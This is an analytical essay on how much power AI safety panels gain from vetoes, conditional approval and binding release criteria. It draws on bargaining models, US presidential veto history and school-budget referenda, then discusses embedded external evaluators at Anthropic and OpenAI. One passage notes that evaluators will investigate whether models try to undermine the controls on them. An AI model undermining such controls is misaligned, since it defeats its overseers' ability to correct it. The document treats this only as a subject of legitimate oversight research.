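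For the panel at 0.3, the right to set conditions is worth much more than the right to refuse, though it is supposedly the lesser power. If the panel can only accept or refuse, a well-informed developer will propose 0.6, and the panel will accept even though this leaves it no better off than no release. With a right to set conditions, it gets its ideal point of 0.3. The argument goes wrong by comparing the condition with a refusal, when the panel would have accepted 0.6. The condition therefore halves the developer's release. The argument holds only where the panel would have refused, as it would a proposal of 0.8, and there the developer also gains from the condition.

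Conditions add nothing to the panel's formal rights, because a panel that may refuse any release may already refuse every release except 0.3. But without binding terms, the panel would not carry out that plan if the developer offered 0.59. The power to set terms matters because the panel then doesn't have to choose whether to refuse such an offer.

The Supreme Court held that the power to refuse a permit does not include the power to demand that the applicant give up constitutional rights in return. This was so even if the district could lawfully have refused Koontz's permit on other grounds. The ruling depends on the link between the demand and a particular piece of land, so it would not cover most conditions on AI releases.

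The two tests are still a useful way to sort such conditions. If a reviewer approves a model only on condition that the developer trains civil servants for free, the condition has no connection with the model's risks. A demand for a million-dollar monitoring system to prevent trivial harm is connected but disproportionate. But a condition that narrows a dangerous release from 0.6 to 0.3 could pass both tests. The tests would stop a panel from using its veto to win concessions on other matters, but would leave its command over the release itself largely intact.

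### Published release criteria

If a panel publishes criteria that only describe what it wants, they help the developer work out how little it has to concede. But if the criteria require the panel to refuse any proposal above 0.3, the panel gets 0.3.

The effect of the criteria therefore depends heavily on their exceptions. Suppose the criteria set a limit of 0.3 but let the panel waive it when the benefits of a release clearly outweigh the risks. The developer submits 0.59 and applies for a waiver. The panel prefers 0.59 to no release, so it has a reason to find that the exception applies. If it does, the developer regains almost everything it lost under the criteria.

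A rule without exceptions can also be too strict. If tests show that a model is safer than anyone expected and the panel would now accept 0.5, it must still hold the developer to 0.3 until somebody changes the rule. Criteria that limit risk would adjust better than criteria that limit the number of customers, at least where the panel can measure the risk.

Binding criteria also protect the developer. If the panel must approve any model that meets the published limit of 0.3, it can't demand 0.2 because it later comes to prefer that figure. The developer can plan for the published limit, and the panel can't invent a special demand for one company. But a general rule can still require too much. George Sheetz had to pay a $23,420 traffic fee to build a small prefabricated house. El Dorado County took the amount from a published schedule without working out how much traffic his house would cause.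 The Supreme Court held unanimously that conditions set by legislation must meet the same constitutional test as conditions set by officials case by case. It did not decide whether a fee for a whole class of properties must be tailored to each property as closely as a fee for a single project.

Who writes the criteria also matters. Suppose a developer sets the limit at 0.6 and requires its safety panel to approve everything up to that limit. A panel at 0.2 then has to approve 0.6, whereas a bare veto would have let it hold the release to 0.4. OpenAI's safety committee does not seem to be bound this way, since it may go beyond the company's own thresholds. Because it can require safeguards, it sits at conditional approval on the ladder, though a bare veto would have been enough for the two delays it has formally requested.

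## What if the blocking body cannot judge what it is shown?

A rule that a panel must refuse any release above 0.3 works only if the panel can tell whether a plan lies at 0.3 or at 0.7. In the models so far, the panel always could, even when the developer was unsure what the panel wanted. Real panels often have to rely on the developer to tell them how well a safeguard works. The developer has usually considered several plans, but the panel sees only the one it submits.

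The developer's choice of plan is evidence about whether the plan is good for the panel. Suppose nine in ten workable plans would be. If the developer had only one plan, a panel that couldn't judge it should approve. If the developer had fifty, about five would be bad for the panel, and the panel should wonder whether the developer chose one of those.

Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, see this suspicion in the US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919. Senators complained that President Woodrow Wilson had left them out when he drafted the treaty with foreign powers. Wilson also refused to reword Article X, which committed members of the League of Nations to aid one another, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge took the vague wording as a sign that its drafters were hiding their purpose.

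### Eight plans and a one-in-four chance of judging them

In the paper's main example, each workable plan is worth x to the developer and 2 − x to the panel, while the fallback is worth 0 to both. A plan is therefore acceptable to the panel if x is below 2 and harmful to it if x is above 2. The value of x varies randomly between plans, following an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so large values are rare. A plan picked at random is worth 1 to each side on average, and about 86 per cent of plans are acceptable to the panel, so the two sides hardly seem to be in conflict.

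If the panel can never judge a plan, the developer submits the one with the highest x. With K plans to choose from, the highest x is on average 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. For three plans this is 1.83, which leaves the panel an average gain of 0.17, so it approves everything. For four plans it is 2.08, which would leave the panel an average loss of 0.08, so it refuses everything.

If the panel can always judge the plans it is shown, the developer submits the acceptable plan it likes best. Having more plans to choose from then does no harm, because it only makes it more likely that an acceptable one exists.

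Suppose there are eight plans and a one-in-four chance that the panel can judge the one it receives. The developer doesn't know whether the panel can. If the panel approved every plan it couldn't judge, a harmful plan would pass three times in four. The developer would submit its overall favourite whenever that was worth more than 4/3 as much as its best acceptable plan. This would happen so often that the panel would do better to refuse the plans it couldn't judge. But if it refused them all, no harmful plan would pass. The developer would then submit only acceptable plans, and the panel would do better to approve.

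Neither rule can last, so the panel has to be unpredictable. In the only equilibrium, it approves about 17 per cent of the plans it can't judge. An acceptable plan then passes about 38 per cent of the time and a harmful one about 13 per cent, so the developer risks a harmful plan only if it is worth roughly three times as much as the best acceptable one. The developer does this just often enough to make the panel indifferent between approving and refusing a plan it can't judge, so the panel is willing to do both. The panel doesn't have to decide at random, as long as the developer can't predict its decision, perhaps because it depends on who attends the meeting.

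As a result, many mutually beneficial proposals fail. About 84 per cent of the developer's proposals would benefit both sides, but only about 34 per cent of all proposals pass. The table compares the average payoffs with those under three alternatives. The last row, derived from the same distribution of plans, shows what effective command would be worth.

| Who chooses among the eight plans | Developer's payoff | Panel's payoff |
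|---|---|---|
| The developer, with a panel that can judge one time in four | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| The developer, after committing to submit only acceptable plans | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| Nobody: a random draw picks the plan to submit | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| The panel, with full knowledge of all eight | 0.13 | 1.88 |

The developer would gain about 55 per cent by letting a plan be drawn at random instead of choosing one, because a panel that couldn't judge the plan would then have no reason to distrust it. The panel likes the random draw even better than the developer's promise, since a developer that keeps its promise still picks plans with x close to 2. A real developer would have trouble arranging such a draw, because it would have to convince the panel that the list of plans was complete and not padded with plans the developer liked.

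### Why ignorance rarely leads to command

This panel gains only 0.10 on average, compared with 1.88 under command, even though it refuses two proposals in three. Its refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of its power. Even a panel that could judge every plan would gain only about 0.53, the same as under the developer's promise, because it would still have to choose between the developer's plan and the fallback.

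As the number of plans grows, the approval rate in the example falls to 25 per cent, and in the limit plans pass only when the panel can judge them. The developer still almost always submits an acceptable plan, because with so many to choose from it can nearly always find one that is barely better for the panel than the fallback. But the panel then has so little to gain from approving that even a very small risk of a harmful plan leads it to refuse. A risk-averse panel, as most safety panels presumably are, refuses even more often.

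Binding criteria help less when the panel can't always check them. Suppose the panel is again at 0.3, the developer can choose any release up to 1 and benefits in proportion to its breadth, and the panel's losses grow with the square of the release's distance from 0.3. If the panel can judge a plan one time in four, the formula that Ali and colleagues derive gives a best target of about 0.37. A stricter target would give the developer more reason to try a full release in the hope that the panel wouldn't notice. The panel must also commit to refusing about four in five of the plans it can't judge. It then gets a release at 0.37 about 40 per cent of the time and no release otherwise, whereas a panel that could always judge would get 0.3 every time.

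The model has only one round, but repeated refusals seem unlikely to help such a panel. The developer learns little about what the panel wants when it refuses a plan it couldn't judge, and the panel may not recognise its ideal point when the developer proposes it. Ill-informed vetoes therefore tend to lead to deadlock or to the panel approving whatever it is shown.

### Teaching the panel and asking for alternatives

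A developer can gain from a panel that is better able to judge its proposals. In the example, raising the chance that the panel can judge from one in four to one in two doubles both sides' payoffs, and about two thirds of proposals pass. The developer submits harmful plans exactly as often as before, but the panel can trust it more, and even the harmful plans pass about twice as often. The developer stops gaining when the chance reaches roughly two thirds. Beyond that point, the panel approves everything it can't judge, so further expertise only catches more of the developer's harmful plans.

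Up to that point, the developer has a selfish reason to brief the panel, lend it engineers or pay for its training. Ali and colleagues suggest this is why lobbyists spend so much on educating regulators who could then catch them out.

Another remedy is to make the developer submit several plans. The menus Kartik and colleagues studied worked because the panel knew what it wanted and could find it on the list. A panel that can't judge the plans has to pick blindly, but it can still benefit. If it can never judge, it is willing to approve a single proposal when there are up to three workable plans. When the developer offers its two favourites, that limit rises to six.

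With eight plans and a one-in-four chance that the panel can judge them, however, a two-plan rule lowers the approval rate from about a third to about a quarter. The developer can now list one acceptable plan in case the panel can judge and one harmful plan in case it can't. A panel that can't judge expects this and refuses both. The panel still does better overall than with a single proposal, because when it can judge it usually finds an acceptable plan on the list, but the developer does worse. When there are very many workable plans, the list has to contain about 37 per cent of them before a panel that can't judge will trust it. A rule that asks for "two or three alternatives" may therefore achieve little if the developer has dozens.

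### When the developer designs the tests

Panels are rarely entirely uninformed, because developers show them test results. Kim and colleagues model a proposer that chooses the test. At first, neither side knows the panel's ideal point, because it depends on something uncertain, such as how dangerous the AI is. The panel sees the result and knows exactly what the test could and couldn't reveal. If its losses grow with the square of the release's distance from its ideal point, it accepts any release up to twice its average estimate of that point.

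Suppose the panel's ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. A value below 0 means the panel wants less access than the fallback allows, for instance because it also wants to withdraw an older model. The average is 0, so a panel that learns nothing refuses every release. The developer's best test reveals only whether the ideal point is above −1/3. If it is, the average rises to 1/3 and the panel accepts a release at 2/3.

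| What the panel learns | Release proposed | Chance of approval | Developer's average loss | Panel's average gain over no release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None would pass | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Its exact ideal point, which the developer doesn't see | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Only whether its ideal point is above −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.41 | 0 |

The developer's test doubles the approval rate that a thorough test would produce. The panel would have refused half of the approved releases if it had known its exact ideal point, and in a quarter of all approved releases it would have wanted no release at all. The panel knows that the test is crude, so it has not been deceived. It approves because the result is just good enough, and on average it ends up no better off than if it had refused everything.

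Controlling the tests helps a developer most when the panel starts out hostile. If the panel's possible ideal points ran from −0.5 to 1, a release at 0.5 would pass without any test, and the best test would reduce the developer's average loss only from 0.25 to 0.21. If the panel were certain to want some release, the developer would do best to reveal nothing. A panel already inclined to approve may therefore receive the least information, unless it can order its own tests.

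### When better search makes both sides worse off

So far, workable plans have been available without a search. Ali and colleagues also consider a proposer who has to look for them and decide when to stop. Suppose that the developer finds three plans a year on average, that the panel can judge a plan one time in four, and that a benefit a year away is worth only 37 per cent of the same benefit today. The developer can't be choosy, so the panel approves any plan it can't judge. The average payoffs are 0.907 for the developer and 0.097 for the panel.

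If the developer finds six plans a year, its payoff drops by 44 per cent, to 0.504, and the panel's by 35 per cent, to 0.063, even though the wait between plans is shorter. Because another plan will be along soon, the developer can pass over modest plans and wait for one that suits it better. The panel foresees this and begins to refuse plans it can't judge. The paper calls these losses a "productivity paradox", but for some ranges of productivity the panel still gains from a faster developer.

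The model seems to apply to AI developers, though the paper is not about AI, because their systems can draft safeguards, release plans and product variants far faster than people can. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public estimate from August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Faster research may not lengthen the list of workable release plans, and nobody has measured whether it does. If the list does grow but the panel gets no better at judging plans, the model suggests that the panel will become more distrustful and refuse more plans, even good ones. A panel with its own AI tools might keep up, and the longer list could then help both sides. The outcome probably depends on whether the developer's search or the panel's scrutiny improves faster.

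### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In late 2026, two developers began to let outsiders see much more of their work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI followed with a similar pledge. The resulting arrangements gave the evaluators no veto, but they can be understood as attempts to make it more likely that someone outside the company can judge what it is doing.

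Embedded evaluators may also show outsiders more of what the company could have proposed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that external evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release, although some of the worst risks can arise while a company is using an unfinished model internally. An evaluator present earlier might also learn which safeguards the developer considered and dropped, which the panel in the cherry-picking model can't see.

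Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the six evaluators could publish their conclusions without a company veto. But Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

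METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state whether they depended on evidence that readers couldn't see.

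METR's access revealed things the public could not have known. Brinsa reports that the private version of Anthropic's August risk report called it "plausible" that the speed-up already exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it concerned. METR could only publish its disagreement, whereas a blocking body could have acted on it at the time.

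How much the redactions matter depends on what the panel has to decide. The panel in the cherry-picking model only needs to know whether a plan is better than the fallback, so a short verdict from an evaluator it trusts would be enough. A panel that sets conditions needs to know which safeguard failed and by how much, and redactions could easily remove those details. Verdicts are also less clear in practice than in the model. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

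### Narrower access at OpenAI

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) describes their tasks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

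According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six has four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The team may explain the limits of its work publicly. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

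The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are tighter. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. They may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce cautions that its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

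Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

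Kim and colleagues' model of test design supports part of the criticism. A developer that decides what outsiders may examine has some of the power of a proposer that designs the test, even if it doesn't intend to use that power. The right to report refused requests is valuable because it stops readers from mistaking a narrow assessment for a broad one, but it doesn't remove the developer's advantage. In the model, the panel already knows everything about the test's limits, and the proposer still gains from having chosen them.

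Information can also arrive too late. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for a security flaw, but a panel or government that relied on the published report might learn of a problem only after making its own decision.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, raises the more basic objection that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. This is right about formal power, but an evaluator without a veto can still strengthen another body's veto. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes the related point that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

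Who receives the full findings therefore affects veto power more than how much the public can read. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The committee will then know things about OpenAI's tests that it might not have learned from the company. But the pilot covers only some of those tests, so the committee will still need other ways to judge the next release that OpenAI asks it to approve.

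## What do real vetoes and laboratory experiments show?

AI safety panels have made too few known decisions to show whether repeated refusals bring them closer to what they want. Other vetoes have longer records. American presidents vetoed more than 2,500 bills between 1789 and 1992, and school boards in some states have to put their budgets to the voters.

### Presidential vetoes since 1945

In *Veto Bargaining*, Cameron (2000) analysed the 434 vetoes that presidents issued from 1945 to 1992. Cameron reports in *The Presidential Veto* that presidents vetoed only about 2 per cent of the bills Congress passed, but as many as 20 per cent of very important bills under divided government, when the president's opponents controlled at least one chamber of Congress.

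Most of the vetoes were trivial. In June 1947 President Harry Truman vetoed the Taft–Hartley Act, one of the most important labour laws of the century, and a week later he vetoed a bill to help the guardian of a single child. A simple count gives both vetoes the same weight. A count of a safety panel's refusals could mislead in the same way if forty were of minor updates and one was of a flagship model.

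Since 1950, presidents have vetoed an average of about 3.5 public bills per two-year Congress under unified government and more than 12 under divided government. When the president's opponents hold a majority in the House, each extra percentage point of seats is associated with about one more veto. The models have trouble accounting for this because seat shares play no direct role in them. They predict more vetoes when the president's and Congress's preferences are further apart, but Cameron found that estimates of this distance explain the number of vetoes very poorly.

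### Concessions after a veto

Cameron first looked for concessions in the legislative histories of bills that Congress passed again after a veto. Wikisum's *Cameron*, an unsigned set of student notes on the book, reports that 80 per cent of these bills contained some concession. Legislative histories can be ambiguous, so in the chapter *Testing the Models* he also used roll-call votes to estimate the size and direction of concessions.

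This method first places legislators on a left–right scale using all their votes. For each bill, it then finds the cut-point, the position that best separates supporters from opponents. In theory, the cut-point lies midway between the bill and the fallback. Suppose a company's board votes on a release at 0.8 when the fallback is 0. Members above 0.4 vote yes. If the safety panel refuses and management returns with 0.6, members above 0.3 vote yes. The cut-point has moved by 0.1, so someone who saw only the votes could infer that the proposal had moved by 0.2.

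Cameron found that shifts towards the president were common and apparently substantial. This is good evidence that vetoes win concessions, because the fallback stays the same from one version of a bill to the next. It isn't evidence of command, because even a substantial concession can leave the vetoer no better off than the fallback. For example, a cut from 0.8 to 0.6 leaves a panel at 0.3 no better off than it would be with no release.

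Congress may make concessions to win over its own members rather than the president. Truman vetoed Republican tax cuts three times in 1947 and 1948. By the time Congress had a version that could win the two-thirds majority needed to override him, it had reduced the cut for the richest taxpayers by 15 per cent. His vetoes changed the law by forcing Congress to bargain with its own wavering members.

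As Cameron expected, Congress often revived important bills after a veto but usually dropped minor ones, probably because time for debate is scarce. His data also supported his prediction that presidents would veto fewer important bills near a deadline, in this case a presidential election. Political scientists had not studied that pattern before, so predicting it is more convincing than explaining a familiar one would have been. The result supports the idea that presidents veto strategically, but it doesn't show that they end up with the bills they like best.

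### What veto threats achieve

*Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann, 2000) examines 443 bills from the same period, 106 of which presidents had threatened to veto. It checks whether Congress changed a bill after a threat, and whether the changes met all of the president's stated objections or only some.

| Congress's response to the threat | Bills in the sample | Bills the president signed | Estimated share of all threatened bills |
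|---|---|---|---|
| No concession | 33 | 0 | 10% |
| Some concessions | 63 | 27 | 64% |
| All objections met | 10 | 10 | 26% |

The sample deliberately includes far more vetoed bills than a random draw would. The last column corrects for this using the study's counts of bills at each level of importance. The 26 per cent figure is rough because it rests on only ten bills.

The bills in the last row come closest to showing command, but they don't prove it. A president who expects to win only two changes may object to only two things, and Congress can then meet every objection without giving him the bill he would have written. An outside observer would have the same difficulty judging a safety panel that listed its objections after private talks with the developer. The study also covers only bills that Congress passed, so it misses any that a veto threat stopped.

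The same data cast doubt on the idea that vetoing bodies can easily bind themselves. For an estimated 53 per cent of threatened bills, presidents signed a version that met only some of their demands. This should never happen in one model that the study tests, where a president publicly commits to refusing any bill outside a stated range and is penalised if he breaks his word. Threats worked more as in Matthews's model, by signalling that the president might refuse, and were usually open to compromise. A safety panel that announces a limit of 0.3, with no rule or penalty behind it, should probably expect developers to treat the limit as an opening position.

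### Comparing bills with the fallback

McCarty and Poole's *Veto Power and Legislation* (1995) reports that Congress overrode only 104 of the 1,448 regular vetoes between 1789 and 1992, so 93 per cent stood. A bare veto can only keep the fallback in place, so counting the vetoes that stand can overstate the president's power.

Their own test is more informative. They estimated the left–right positions of bills, fallbacks, legislators and presidents from 1961 to 1986, and asked what determined a bill's distance from the president. If the setter model is right and the veto constrains Congress, the bill should be as far from the president as the fallback is. If the veto doesn't constrain Congress, the bill should be where its proposer wants it. Under effective command, the bill would be at the president's ideal point, wherever the fallback and the proposer were.

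McCarty and Poole found strong evidence for the basic structure of the setter model but rejected several of its predictions. They suggest that Congress may not have known exactly what presidents wanted, or that presidents may have influenced which bills came up. The second possibility matters for AI because presidents can do more than block bills. They also send Congress draft laws and have whole departments to help write them. Cameron (2012), in *Vetoes, Bargaining, and Boundary Conditions*, thinks these powers probably matter more than the veto. A safety panel without a drafting staff should therefore not expect to do as well as a president.

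### Why a veto lowers spending but doesn't raise it

*Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions* (Kiewiet and McCubbins, 1988) studied the yearly bills that fund federal agencies. It found that the veto helps a president who wants to spend less than Congress does, but gives one who wants to spend more no effective way to get it.

The fallback explains much of this. Legally, an agency whose funding bill fails gets nothing, but stopgap laws have usually kept spending near its earlier level. Suppose that level is 100, Congress wants 130 and the president wants 105. The president will accept anything from 100 to 110, so the veto forces Congress to cut its proposal by 20, from 130 to 110. If instead the president wants 130 and Congress wants 105, the veto has no effect, because Congress proposes 105 and the president signs, preferring it to 100.

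If the fallback were zero, the president who wanted 105 would accept up to 210 to keep the agency open, and Congress could get the 130 it wants. So the veto restrains spending only because a refusal does little damage. If instead the president wanted 130 and Congress wanted 105, he could use the veto to keep spending above 105 only if the fallback were also above 105. With a fallback of 120, for example, he would refuse any cut, and spending would stay at 120.

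A safety panel's veto has the same bias, so the panel can use it to narrow a release but not to get more outside testing. It would do better under a rule that required extensive testing unless the panel agreed to less.

Spending bills are useful evidence because amounts of money are easier to measure than positions on a left–right scale. But, as McCarty and Poole point out, Kiewiet and McCubbins had to use the final amounts to measure both what Congress wanted and what bargaining produced. They therefore couldn't use their data to test the setter model against some rival models.

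### School budgets when the fallback changes

Every president has had the veto, so researchers can't compare presidents with and without it. School budgets do allow a comparison, because districts have differed in which budget takes effect if the proposed one is rejected.

Romer and Rosenthal tested their setter model in Oregon, where the law fixed each district's fallback independently of what the school board wanted. In many districts the fallback was too low to run the schools, so boards could use the threat of closure to win larger budgets. The results fitted the setter model better than the idea that spending follows the median voter. Boards could also hold another vote after a defeat, so a board seeking the largest expected budget would start high and lower its proposal after each refusal, much as the developer does under skimming.

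Comparing districts leaves room for doubt, because districts with a low fallback may differ in other ways. Oregon then changed the rule so that, from 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected a budget could still spend at least as many dollars as in the previous year. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this "safety net" sharply limited the boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

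This is the evidence from real vetoes that bears most directly on command. Voters had a veto both before and after 1987, but the consequences of using it changed. A better fallback improves the outcome for a body with a bare veto and makes no difference to one with command. Oregon's voters had a bare veto. Other things may also have changed in those years, and because the reform was statewide, it left no untouched districts in the state for comparison. Voters are also harder to organise than a panel, because they can't meet, agree on a figure and refuse everything else until they get it.

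The safety net worked against voters who wanted less spending. Because the fallback was at least last year's budget, a board that won a large increase once could keep it, apart from the effect of inflation.

The same veto can produce different results. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied budget votes in 544 New York districts in the 1975–76 school year. Large districts behaved more like the setter who wants to spend as much as possible, while proposals in small districts were closer to what the median voter wanted. Voters in small districts may have had more power, but it could equally be that their boards shared their tastes and had nothing to concede. Similarly, when a safety panel drawn from the developer's own circle agrees with the developer, it is unclear whether the panel's veto had any influence or the two already wanted the same thing.

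Rejecting a school budget once doesn't seem to give New York's voters a lasting reputation. Ehrenberg, Ehrenberg and colleagues found in *Why Do School District Budget Referenda Fail?* that a defeat in one year made a defeat in the next neither more nor less likely. Perhaps boards became more cautious while voters became bolder, and the two effects cancelled out. But the finding doesn't support the hope that a panel can refuse once and get better terms for years.

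### Vetoes staged for an audience

The bargaining models treat a veto as a mistake or a tactic in a search for agreement. Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty offered a different explanation in *The politics of blame* (2001). In their model, Congress knows exactly what the president will accept, but voters don't. Congress sometimes sends him a bill it knows he will veto, so that voters will think he is extreme.

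A developer could do the same to a safety panel. Suppose the public would like a release at 0.7 and thinks the panel is equally likely to be at 0.2 or 0.6, which is an average of 0.3 away from the public. The developer knows that the panel is at 0.2 and would accept at most 0.4, but proposes 0.6 anyway. When the panel refuses, the public learns that it is at 0.2, which is 0.5 away, and may start to ask why such a panel has a veto. The developer has given up a release at 0.4 to make the public question the veto.

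Staging a veto makes sense only if the proposer cares enough about public opinion to give up an agreement, and if the public doesn't already know the blocking body's position. Groseclose and McCarty found that, between 1956 and 1992, presidents' approval ratings fell after major vetoes under divided government, but not after minor vetoes or those under unified government. But trying to blame the other side can backfire. In a survey experiment on President Barack Obama's 2015 veto of the Keystone pipeline bill, people who learned that Congress had provoked the veto were more likely to blame Congress. *Presidents' Vetoes and Audience Costs* reports that people oppose vetoes on average, but that their reactions vary greatly with the policy.

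Gilmour compared the two explanations in *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*. He reasoned that a bill's fate should be in doubt when it passes if Congress is unsure what the president will accept, but that a veto should be widely expected if Congress wants one. He read newspaper reports written when the vetoed bills passed, covering six Congresses between 1987 and 2000, all under divided government.

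Of 78 vetoes that mattered, reporters had described 30 as certain or expected, and the president had plainly threatened another 17, for a total of 60 per cent. Only 13 were in doubt. The rest were mostly bills that had enough votes for an override. To check whether such forecasts were reliable, Gilmour looked at 86 controversial bills that became law. Reporters had predicted a certain veto for none of them, and only one still faced a threat when it passed.

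The result is a serious problem for the view that most vetoes come from uncertainty, but it doesn't show that most were staged. Gilmour counts 28 of the 78 as staged, because they dealt with popular causes such as family leave or tax cuts. In 1995 Republicans sent President Bill Clinton several spending bills that everyone expected him to veto, but Gilmour thinks they wanted those bills to become law and had overestimated their own power.

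The test is also better evidence about vetoes than about the power to veto, because a sample of vetoes leaves out any bill that Congress weakens after a threat and the president then signs. Concessions could therefore be common even if every veto in the sample were for show. Gilmour himself thinks that Congress and the president are very good at settling their differences without a veto when neither wants to embarrass the other.

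Repeated vetoes can reflect either political point-making or real bargaining. Gilmour found twelve cases since the 1950s in which one president vetoed two bills on similar subjects. In seven of them, observers had expected both vetoes. Congress might pass a provocative bill in such cases to make its point, and then a milder one to have something to show. But the vetoes of two housing bills in 1959 look like real bargaining. President Dwight Eisenhower had given no clear warning, and Congress scaled the bill back after each veto until the third version became law.

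Cameron accepts that staged vetoes occur but considers them special events. He argues that most vetoes are too obscure to have an audience to impress. Gilmour reports that Cameron's book found only five clear examples between 1945 and 1992. The difference between five and 28 probably reflects both different standards of proof and greater hostility between the parties in the later period.

Because this tactic needs an audience, an AI developer would probably gain little from using it against a panel that works in private. Once the panel's refusals become public, a developer that returns with a narrower proposal may have learned what the panel wants, or it may have known all along and used the first proposal to make a point.

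### Bargaining in the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher sets the ideal points and the fallback and so knows them exactly, which nobody does in Congress. Yet when Cameron and McCarty wrote their review in 2004, they knew of little or no experimental work on veto games by political scientists.

In a 1984 laboratory study, Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller asked whether an agenda setter imposes her will on a committee, as in the setter model, or bargains with it. The setters generally did not impose their will, and the voters did better than the model predicts. Eavey and Miller took this as evidence of bargaining.

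Economists have a much larger body of evidence from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. If both cared only about money, the proposer would keep nearly everything. In practice, proposers usually offer 40 to 50 per cent, and people refuse about half of the offers below 20 per cent.

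These percentages can be translated to the release scale. Count each side's gain as how much closer a release is to its ideal point than no release would be. For a panel at 0.3, the two gains always add up to 0.6 when the release is between 0.3 and 0.6:

- at 0.6, the developer has the whole gain and the panel has none;
- at 0.48, the panel has 20 per cent;
- at 0.36, the panel has 40 per cent;
- at 0.3, the gain is split evenly.

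An even split thus gives the panel exactly its ideal point, wherever that point lies above the fallback. If a panel preferred no release to a lopsided deal, and the developer knew this, the panel would have effective command. It wouldn't need a reputation, a binding rule or uncertainty about its wishes. If safety panels behaved like the players in these experiments, releases would end up between 0.3 and 0.36, far below the 0.6 in the setter model.

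This is suggestive, but it falls far short of a finding about oversight. Players in the ultimatum game divide money, which has the same unit for both of them, but there is no common unit for deciding when a developer's revenue and a panel's peace of mind are evenly divided. Players also refuse on their own behalf, whereas a panel member who turns down a useful medical model because the terms seem unfair deprives patients of it, and may feel less free to refuse. As Cameron and McCarty point out, the game also leaves out two situations that occur with real vetoes, where the blocking body would accept the proposer's favourite option or would accept nothing. And because the fallback is fixed, the game can't show how changing it would affect the outcome.

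John Kagel, Hankyoung Sung and Eyal Winter studied vetoes more directly in 2010, with committees that divided money. Committees with a veto holder took longer to agree and reached less consensus than committees without one. The veto made its holder a much stronger proposer, and the other members were far more willing to compromise than the holder was. Nunnari's veto holders also increased their share when others made the proposals.

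In both experiments the veto holder could also make proposals, so the results can't show how much of its advantage would remain if it could only accept or reject other people's. A further experiment could remove the right to propose, hide the veto holder's ideal point and allow many rounds. Experimenters could then change the fallback and see whether the outcome moves with it.

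## Did blocking releases give the US government command over frontier AI models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government intervened in releases by two AI developers within a fortnight. It imposed controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just launched, and asked OpenAI to offer a new model only to approved customers at first. Both companies complied, and both had their main models on general sale by early July. These episodes are the closest there is to a test of what a government can gain from a veto over frontier AI, although the US government could do more than veto and much of what the parties agreed is secret.

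### An invitation to share models and an order to restrict two

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides would choose together. The National Security Agency would use a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which were capable enough to be covered.

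Trump expressly stated that this part of the order created no mandatory licence. On paper, the government gained an early look at new models but no right to refuse them. But the order left every agency's existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department's power over exports soon mattered more than the framework.

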